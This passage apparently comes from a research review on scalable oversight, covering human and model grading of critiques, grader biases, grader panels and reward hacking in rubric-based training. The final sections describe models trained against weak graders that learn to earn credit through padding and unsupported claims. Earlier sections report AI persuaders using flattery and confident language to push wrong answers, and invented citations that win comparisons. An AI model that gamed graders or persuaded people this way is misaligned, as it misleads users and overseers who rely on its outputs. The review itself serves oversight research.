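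These percentages don't measure the same thing, because CriticGPT selected the answers in the 24% group. Suppose it reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, including every answer that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. The rate among the flagged answers would be 24% even if the critiques changed nobody's mind. CriticGPT would still be useful for choosing which answers to recheck, but the result doesn't show how much its explanations helped.

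Results were less encouraging in a test with known right answers. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed the tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the bugs were too subtle for the critic, since it had taken many attempts to produce solutions that people found hard to tell apart.

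### Why a known bug steadies judgment

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. The contractors agreed least on ordinary ChatGPT code with no bug identified in advance, and significantly more when the code contained a planted bug and they could read its description. On the separate questions, they agreed most about whether a critique included the known bug, and less about whether it was comprehensive, made trivial complaints or invented problems.

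Without a known bug, a rater has to work out whether obscure claims about the program are true and whether the critique missed anything serious. Two careful raters may check different claims or find different omissions. When they have a description of a known bug, both can look for that bug and see whether the critique explains it. The programs in the two groups also differed, so the description may not account for all of the increase in agreement.

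More consistent judgments also seemed to produce better critics. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse on automated tests, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent comparisons had weakened the reward model.

But a known bug covers only one of the points a critique might make. Suppose the program also has a security hole that nobody planted. A critique that finds the hole but misses the planted bug fails the question raters agree on most. It can still win on coverage and overall quality only if the raters realize the hole is real.

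### Padded, confident and unchecked text

Goldberg and colleagues tested the effect of length directly. They took ten reviews and made each one longer without adding anything useful, for example by repeating its summary or copying in the paper's abstract. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either an original or a padded version.

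The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 on average, against 3.73 for the originals. Goldberg and colleagues also asked people to rate four separate qualities on a five-point scale. Padding raised coverage by 0.83 points, constructiveness by 0.37, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25. Asking separate questions doesn't remove the bias if raters answer them from a general impression. But each person saw only one version, and someone who saw both together might have noticed the repetition.

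People also prefer critiques that reach a welcome conclusion. The same researchers compared how authors rated favorable and unfavorable reviews of their own papers. They matched reviews of the same paper that were similar in length and rated within a point of each other by outsiders. Authors scored the favorable ones 1.4 points higher. A developer judging critiques of its own model could have a similar bias.

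False claims can make a text more appealing if nobody checks them. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), people who preferred one of two texts praised its concrete evidence and its use of relevant studies, but an AI system had made the studies up. A critique that cites a nonexistent security standard could win a comparison in the same way.

Confident wording may have a similar effect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes an experiment in which people took a quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for a particular answer in a live chat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than people with an incentive to persuade, both when it argued for right answers, which raised quiz scores, and when it argued for wrong ones, which lowered them. An analysis of the messages suggests that the model's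 more confident language may have been the reason.

Experience with a critic seems to protect people from being misled only if they find out when the critic was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. Depending on the group, a language model acting as the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions.

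| After each discussion | Persuaded by a model that had been right | Persuaded by a model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted the reliable model no more than the unreliable one. Jones and colleagues treat the models, at 38% and 48%, as equally persuasive, so the apparent advantage for the model that had been wrong is probably chance. In another experiment, where everyone got feedback, participants relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

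Judging critiques is usually more like the condition without feedback, since raters seldom learn which critique was right. But the researchers chose questions that people find hard (students in a trial run got 47% right) and instructed the models to argue for wrong answers, so an expert comparing two honest critiques should be harder to mislead.

A rationale can also change how people see the answer it discusses. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), reading GPT-4o's arguments for and against answers to commonsense questions shifted people's ratings of how plausible the answers were. So a rater who reads a critique before examining the work may judge both differently than if they had examined the work first.

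People don't always accept bad critiques, though. In the summary experiment by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers who saw model critiques made valid criticisms roughly as often as those who didn't.

### Is a critique easier to judge than the work?

One reply to these problems is that judging a critique is still easier than judging the work itself. A critique of a long proof points to the steps that matter, so its reader doesn't have to search for them. If the critique is also too hard to judge, someone can critique the critique, and so on. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates, many of whom had worked full time labeling data.

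The study used multiple-choice questions from Chinese exams, with 64 questions in each of five subjects. Two people answered a question and explained their reasoning. Other people read both answers, and each wrote a critique and gave their own answer. Someone then read both original answers and two of these critiques, and gave a final answer.

Each level draws on more people's work, so it should do better than one person answering alone. The researchers therefore also took majority votes among answers and among critiques, with the same total effort. The table shows the share of final answers that were right, using the more accurate of the two votes.

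| Subject | One answer | One critique | Best vote for the same effort | Critique of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| Math | 66.3% | 82.5% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Accuracy rose at each level in every subject, and in four of the five subjects the final critics finished faster than the people who answered from scratch. But much of the gain came from having more people work on the question. In every subject except math, the critique of critiques beat the best vote by one question or less. The researchers tried a third level in English and math, and it beat the votes by about four points in English and three in math.

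Wen and colleagues then had people judge answers from two Qwen models to math and English questions, which the models answered more accurately than the people did. Reading the models' answers made people much more accurate. On the English test, their accuracy rose from 34% to 59% with the smaller model and to 67% with the larger one, in each case slightly above the model's own accuracy.

Further levels didn't help consistently. Across the four combinations of test and model, reading the models' critiques as well changed the number of right answers by +2, +1, +5 and −2 out of 64. Adding critiques of those critiques then changed it by −1, −3, −2 and +5.

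These experiments also measured whether people reached the right answer, not whether they could tell which critique was better. People could reach the right answer despite a bad critique, as in the correction tests described earlier. With an audit report or a critique of a large program, there may be no list of options and no answer to check against.

A second critique also doesn't necessarily catch what the first one missed. In the researchers' tests with models alone, when both answers were wrong, a small Qwen model that critiqued them reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time. When two critiques were both wrong, it reached the right answer 1.6% of the time.

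Evidence from peer review also casts doubt on the idea that critiques are easier to judge. When two people each rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better 28% to 32% of the time, excluding ties. Goldberg and colleagues compare this with the 25% to 30% disagreement among reviewers rating papers at the 2016 conference. The conferences and rating forms differed, but people were evidently not much more consistent about critiques than about papers.

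### When raters disagree

Raters may disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Ann might prefer a critique because she believes its claim about a security hole, while Ben has checked the code and knows the claim is false. Raters may also agree on every fact and still prefer different critiques, for example when one critique explains a single serious security hole and the other explains five smaller faults that make the program hard to maintain.

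The main practical test is to give both raters the missing information and ask them again. If Ann changes her mind when she sees Ben's check, her first choice was an error. If the raters still disagree once they accept the same facts, they probably have different priorities. Having raters revisit their judgments later, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, helps identify careless judgments.

Scores alone rarely separate the two causes. Goldberg and colleagues looked for the single rule that best predicted a review's overall score from its scores for understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. Raters' overall scores differed from the rule's predictions by an average of 0.45 points on the seven-point scale. Some of that gap probably exists because raters weighted the four qualities differently, but some may come from carelessness or from qualities the form left out.

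Majority voting works well when raters' errors are independent. If each rater has a 70% chance of picking the better critique, a majority of five picks it 84% of the time. But voting amplifies an error that most raters share, so if 70% of people would believe a made-up citation, a majority of five will believe it 84% of the time.

High agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters are right. In *JudgmentBench*, two raters agreed about which quality level was better 66.2% of the time. If each rater had an independent 66.9% chance of being right on any given pair, they would have agreed only about 56% of the time. Some pairs may have been easy and others close to a coin toss. The raters may also have shared a preference for something other than the intended quality, such as length.

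When groups of raters have different priorities, their average preference depends on who is on the panel. Suppose 90% of security engineers prefer the critique about the security hole, but only 20% of the programmers who maintain the code do. That critique wins 55% of the votes if the panel has equal numbers of each group, but 38% if three-quarters of the panel are maintainers. More raters would make either figure more precise but would not remove this dependence. Reporting each group's preference separately lets readers use the result that fits their needs.

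## How reliable are language models as graders?

Model graders have become the usual way to evaluate what language models write, because human graders are slow and expensive. On ordinary chatbot answers, model graders agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. They do worse when it is hard to tell which answer is better, as is often the case with critiques.

### Four forms of grading

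Suppose a program has two serious bugs. One critique explains that an attacker can read private files, and another explains that the program crashes on empty input. Both are correct, and each misses one bug. How a grader treats them depends partly on the form of grading.

| Form | What it assumes about good critiques | Likely result here |
|---|---|---|
| A single score for each critique | They fit on one scale, whatever points they make | Similar scores |
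| A choice between two | One is better than the other | One loses, unless the grader can declare a tie |
| Grading beside a reference | They make much the same points as the reference | The critique closer to the reference wins |
| A rubric checked item by item | They share features that someone listed in advance | Depends on the list |

A rubric can be as narrow as a reference answer. The criterion "mentions the private files" excludes the critique about the crash, while "explains a bug that would affect users" allows a critique about either problem.

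Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared several of these forms in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using small Qwen 3 models. They gave the grader each pair of answers in both orders and asked it to pick the better one. The table gives the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| What the grader had | Hard chat questions | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two answers only | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
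| A reference answer as well | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% |
| A rubric as well | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Written reasoning before the verdict | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The rubric worked best on safety, where the right response follows from a policy that someone can write down. Reasoning worked best elsewhere, but not for every model. The smallest one, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on hard chat questions and safety even when it reasoned first.

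Narrow checks can also replace a single overall judgment. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) uses five graders for math solutions, one for the final answer and four for different kinds of reasoning error. Their combined verdicts had an F1 of 0.93 against human labels. An overall score can be wrong even when the grader finds the error. In two examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the grader named the student's key mistake and still gave the solution too many points.

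### From MT-Bench to current graders

Model grading in its current form dates largely from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six chatbots answered the 80 two-part questions of MT-Bench, which cover subjects such as writing, math and coding. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other (81%).

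Those figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its choice when the order of the answers changed. When both are counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when two chatbots were similar in quality to nearly 100% when one was much better.

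When people disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better, though people may also have deferred to an explanation that sounded confident.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine providers. Raw agreement with people on MT-Bench was 79% to 85%, no higher than GPT-4's figure from 2023. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. Much of the rest probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. If so, graders and people often disagree about whether two answers are equally good, which is a problem for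 grading critiques because many pairs of critiques are equally good.

The graders differed far more on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons with objectively correct verdicts. Kappa ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so matching people's preferences among chatbot answers is weak evidence that a grader can recognize a correct answer.

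Graders do fairly well when the labels are clear. In *EVIDENT* (2026), three graders sorted 126 records of AI agents operating a computer into four outcomes, such as task failure and hallucinated success, and matched human labels 88% to 92% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether the agent had evidence for its claims, and few were about whether it had finished the task. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 checked answers about geography and agreed with a human annotator on 85% of labels (kappa 0.685). The model gave the harsher label in 65% of the disagreements.

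A grader's reliability can also depend on whether a person or a model wrote the text. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded solutions to German law problems. It passed a formal test of whether it could replace a human reviewer for solutions written by people, but failed for solutions written by language models. This is a bad sign for oversight, where models write many of the texts that need grading.

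### Grading critiques and rationales

*CriticEval* brought model grading to critiques in 2024, when GPT-4 used its reference critiques to grade others across nine kinds of task.

In 2025, *MM-CRITIC* took a similar approach to critiques of 4,471 answers to tasks that involve images. GPT-4o was given an expert answer and wrote each reference critique, and GPT-4.1 graded other critiques by comparing them with the reference. The reference always counts as 8 out of 10, so a better critique can score higher, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques averaged 8.5. Recall against a reference can't reward a critique for being better than the reference, because the score reaches its maximum once the critique covers all of the reference's points. The drawback of *MM-CRITIC*'s method is that a weak reference critique also counts as 8.

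GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher scores. It gave Qwen2.5-VL-32B's critiques 8.2 and the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 6.9, although the two models were about equally good at deciding whether an answer was right (82.9% and 83.4%). The researchers attribute the gap in scores to the smaller model's longer critiques. Those critiques may also have been more thorough, so the result doesn't prove that GPT-4.1 rewarded length itself.

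To check for favoritism, the researchers regraded five models' critiques using references from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with GPT-4.1 and then Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader. The only change in the ranking was that the Claude grader put OpenAI's o4-mini above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the opposite of what a preference for its own family would produce. But this check compares model graders with one another, so it can't detect a preference for longer critiques that they share.

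Results for explanations are less encouraging. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models graded passages meant to explain a model's predictions of European Court of Human Rights rulings. Their agreement with a legal expert was usually only fair (kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). The study used 30 documents, so this estimate is very uncertain.

### How a reference helps and misleads

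A reference answer helps most when only one answer is valid. In *KCSAT-ML* (2026), GPT-5 was given the correct answers to math exam questions and used them to grade responses. Its grades agreed with an exact rule-based check on 99.3% of 70,431 responses.

A reference solution can help keep a grader from being misled by the answers it is grading. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten math questions, in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers misled it. When it worked through each problem before grading, failures fell to 6, though it often repeated the mistakes in the answers. When the researchers had it solve each problem without seeing the answers, then gave it that solution as a reference, failures fell to 3.

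When several answers are valid, a reference answer can make a grader too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader with people on legal questions that had official answers. For 10.8% of all responses, people accepted the answer but the grader rejected it, while the reverse happened for 0.9%. The grader rejected 15% of the responses people considered correct, including some that were true but less specific than the official answer.

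One remedy is to tell the grader that other answers may be right. *GPBam* (2026) instructs its graders of German law essays to credit legally sound departures from the reference solution. The grader then has to judge for itself whether a departure is legally sound, although the reference was meant to spare it that work.

### Order, length and language

To measure order effects, researchers show a grader the same two texts in both orders. If it picks whichever comes first both times, its choice depends on order, not quality. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four graders this way, each on 1,200 pairs. When the graders had to pick a winner, they contradicted themselves in this way on between 24% of pairs (gpt-oss-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1).

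The same grader can favor the first answer in one test and the second in another. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). When it compared summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it picked whichever came second both times for 273 pairs and whichever came first both times for 27.

The problem seems to appear on difficult comparisons. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first answer almost exactly half the time. On the pairs of experiment designs described below, it was right in about 66% of trials but right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice changed with the order on about 46% of them. The two measures differ, and an even split can hide reversals that cancel out. Still, good results on chatbot answers clearly don't guarantee good results on harder material.

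The usual remedy for order bias, which Zheng and colleagues proposed, is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the grader picks the same text both times. Any other result is a tie. This stops order from deciding the winner, but a tie can then mean either that two critiques are equally good or that the grader failed to distinguish them.

Length misleads current graders less than it misled some early ones. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Norman and colleagues tested 21 graders on ordinary answers and found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict. But when Jayarao and colleagues had a model pad the worse answer on purpose, their 4-billion-parameter grader gave consistent verdicts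 only 74% of the time, or 83% if it reasoned first.

Graders may also favor the language they know best. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders, including GPT-5.1, on exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Each grader chose between a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in another language, and was told to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most graders were more accurate if the right answer was also in English, so they were favoring English answers whether or not those answers were right.

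One possible reason is that models give higher ratings to text that is more predictable to them. Zhou and colleagues tested this on one grader, M-Prometheus-14B, and found only a modest tendency to rate less predictable answers lower (correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4). The grader also favored English answers over equally predictable Chinese ones. Predictability is therefore only part of the explanation, at least for this grader.

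### Favoritism and circular choices

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. They couldn't tell whether this was favoritism toward their own answers, because both models also favored some others. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a good model's answers may deserve higher scores, so it compares a grader's scores for its own answers with trusted judgments of the same answers.

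A grader's mistakes on hard questions can also look like favoritism. Suppose a grader prefers its own wrong answer to a right one on 40% of hard questions, and prefers an equally capable model's wrong answer on 36% of them. Favoritism can then explain only the 4-point difference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) introduces a baseline of this kind. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), one recent analysis attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to graders' uncertainty. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that graders favor models from their own family even when they use a rubric.

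Model graders, like human raters, can make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A grader that chose by coin flip would do this with a quarter of all sets of three critiques. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo generally made more circular choices when the models it compared were closer in quality. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker grader, made more of them than GPT-4 Turbo at every quality gap. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) also concludes, from later studies, that weaker graders make more circular choices.

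A grader that compares critiques in pairs can make circular choices, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Guessing would explain this, but circular choices don't always mean a worse grader. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that graders that wrote out their reasoning before choosing were more accurate than those that chose immediately, yet made more circular choices. Scoring each critique separately prevents circular choices, but it also hides any real conflict between criteria such as accuracy and coverage.

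### Stable scores and aging graders

A model can grade consistently and still be inaccurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small models scored 300 answers three times each. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively, with the average of nine human raters. The human raters agreed with each other almost completely (0.967), so disagreement among them can't explain the weak correlations. Llama's scores were also too high by an average of 23 points on a 100-point scale.

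Both models are old and small, but Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in newer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had repeat reliability above 0.95 but were the two graders most affected by order.

Developers often train smaller models to grade, and these graders can become less accurate as the models they grade improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models to pick the correct answer to a math problem from two options. The training answers came from weak models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems. When the graders judged answers from stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%, the graders' accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points, depending on the grader and the training method.

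Training graders on the stronger models' answers instead of the weaker models' raised their accuracy on the stronger models' answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Their accuracy on the weaker models' answers changed little, ranging from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1. New questions were often a bigger problem than new models. Graders were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions they hadn't seen in training. A developer who used a critique grader on a better critic and a new kind of work would introduce both changes at once.

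### Judging a fault the grader could not find

Suppose a critique claims that an experiment proves nothing because the researchers tuned their method on the test data. To judge that claim, a grader needs much of the same knowledge it would need to find the fault itself. If it couldn't have found the fault, it may not be able to tell a true critique from a convincing false one.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with an added methodological flaw that typically changed only 2% of the text. Graders saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the sounder design both times, which random guessing would achieve for 25% of pairs. The best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, did so for about 78% to 79%.

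These scores somewhat understate the models' ability. The researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy, and human checks suggest that about 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid. A grader that was perfect on valid pairs and guessed on the rest would score about 90%.

A false critique could exploit the graders' mistakes. One grader chose a design that leaked information because the design openly disclosed the leak. Another chose a flawed design because it followed common practice. A third called excluding certain failures from a win rate "a red flag" when the sound design came first, but praised it when that design came second.

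The main reply, as with human raters, is that checking a specific claim is often easier than finding it. To check a critique's claim that a program crashes on empty input, a grader can run it on empty input. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 checked single claims in critiques about as well as a postgraduate. In the comparison of scorers described earlier, model graders were also much better at recognizing sound critiques when they had access to a human one.

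Tampered ML also offers some support. When a grader chose correctly in only one order, a second model compared its reasons with a description of the flaw. The more capable graders had correctly identified the flaw in more than 86% of these cases. They could recognize the flaw, even though they chose wrongly when the order changed.

But most of this evidence comes from tests where the grader had a trustworthy reference, such as a correct solution or a description of the flaw. Judging a flaw can also be harder than finding it. In Tampered ML, a grader could locate the altered passage just by comparing the two designs, yet the best models often failed to judge what the change did to the experiment. The reply is therefore strong for claims that a grader can test directly and much weaker for claims about whether evidence supports a conclusion.

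Human labels can correct some of a grader's errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no method of correcting for bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

### Panels of graders

Another approach is to combine several graders' votes. As with human raters, the benefit depends on how independent their errors are. A common estimate of how many independent graders a panel is worth is

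$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

where $k$ is the number of graders and $\bar{\rho}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli tested nine graders from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 independent graders. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only 2.6.

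The nine-member panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent voters with the same accuracy would be right 99.99% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

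Panels had looked better in a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, but Kohli explains that the study compared them with the average grader, which is easier to beat than the best one. But choosing the best grader in advance requires trusted labels, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice for someone who has none.

More accurate graders don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent graders. Ten weaker graders, made from five open models with two prompts each, were equivalent to about 3.5 in the main test.

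Mixing strong and weak graders increased independence but didn't always make the verdict more accurate. A panel of six frontier models and five open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent graders, yet its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the frontier models had less of an advantage over the open ones, and the mixed panel was right more often than the frontier models alone (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

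A panel can also even out differences in harshness, which is why *GPBam* takes the median score from models from three developers. A median doesn't correct a bias that all the graders share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found one such bias: LLM graders' ratings of a model's behavior tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behavior did not.

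Shared errors can also make a small difference between two critics look certain. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons and had ten graders vote on each. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a statistically significant winner in 79% of samples, but treating each comparison as a single observation gave one in only 52%.

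## What happens when a model is trained against the grader?

A model in training learns to repeat answers that score well, including those the grader scored highly by mistake. In several 2026 experiments, scores kept rising after the answers had stopped improving.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers and gets a reward for each one, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. For a math problem, a program can calculate the reward by checking the final answer. For an open-ended question, developers often use a rubric written for that question, and the grader decides whether each answer meets each criterion.

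Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it shouldn't. Let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader decides that the criterion applies to the answer, and 0 if not. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric has a weight of 5 for warning about bleeding, 3 for advising the user to ask a pharmacist, and −2 for making a false medical claim, so an answer without a false claim earns 2 points. An answer that gives only the warning gets (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. A longer answer that adds the advice and a false claim gets (5 + 3 + 0)/10, or 0.8. Training favors the longer answer even though the grader detected the false claim.

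Training can exploit weaknesses in the grader or in the rubric. For example, the grader might give credit for a warning about bleeding when the answer says only to be careful about mixing medicines. A better grader would fix that. But if the rubric had no penalty for false claims, an answer could recommend a dangerous dose and still get full marks from a grader that applied the rubric correctly.

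### Training against a weak grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI models, studied these two weaknesses separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions in separate runs. For each subject, they trained it once against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but its grades didn't affect training.

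Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit. They then measured the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
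| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21% throughout |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28% throughout |

The starting level of 39% is weaker evidence of exploitation than the rise to 65%. A grader that is inconsistent on borderline criteria will credit some by chance at each check, and those mistakes count as newly credited even if the model has learned nothing. Chance alone wouldn't explain why the share kept growing. The researchers saw a similar rise of about 25 points when they trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak grader.

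Training against the weak grader helped at first. In medicine, the panel's average score for the answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the score from the weak grader kept rising. The pattern was the same on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, where the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, but its listed scores give about a fifth. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and then held almost steady.

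Language models sorted 53,447 of the wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake the grader made. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions.

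A test on fixed answers would have given little sign of this difference. When the researchers compared the graders' judgments with those of medical and science experts on existing answers, the strong grader scored only 4 to 6 points higher than the weak one (about 80 against 75, averaging the F1 scores for passes and fails). A model may eventually learn to mislead even a strong grader. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model, given enough training, discovered patterns that misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

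### Higher scores for worse answers

The strong grader greatly reduced the first problem, but the medical model trained against it still got worse in the panel's overall comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare its answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it.

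The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics is a likely explanation. The researchers classified nearly 13,000 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a particular format. Another 8.6% rewarded avoiding something, such as a false or invented claim. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. At those weights, the gain on inclusion added 13.4 points to the score and the loss on avoidance subtracted 0.2.

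Disclaimers increased most, with answers meeting 60.4% of the criteria that asked for them, up from 25.6%. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Answers that met more inclusion criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false ones (0.20). But the share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with inclusion (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come mostly from making more claims.

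The link to rubric design is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't train a model on more balanced rubrics for comparison. They also ran each setting only once. The panel may share blind spots with the training graders. For judging without a rubric, the researchers instructed the panel to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favors the original model.

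The decline was also much smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The questions must have made a difference, since the judges didn't see the rubrics and the model had trained on the same rubrics as before. The researchers suggest that effects were weaker on HealthBench because its rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on avoiding things, but that can't explain the smaller fall in these ratings.

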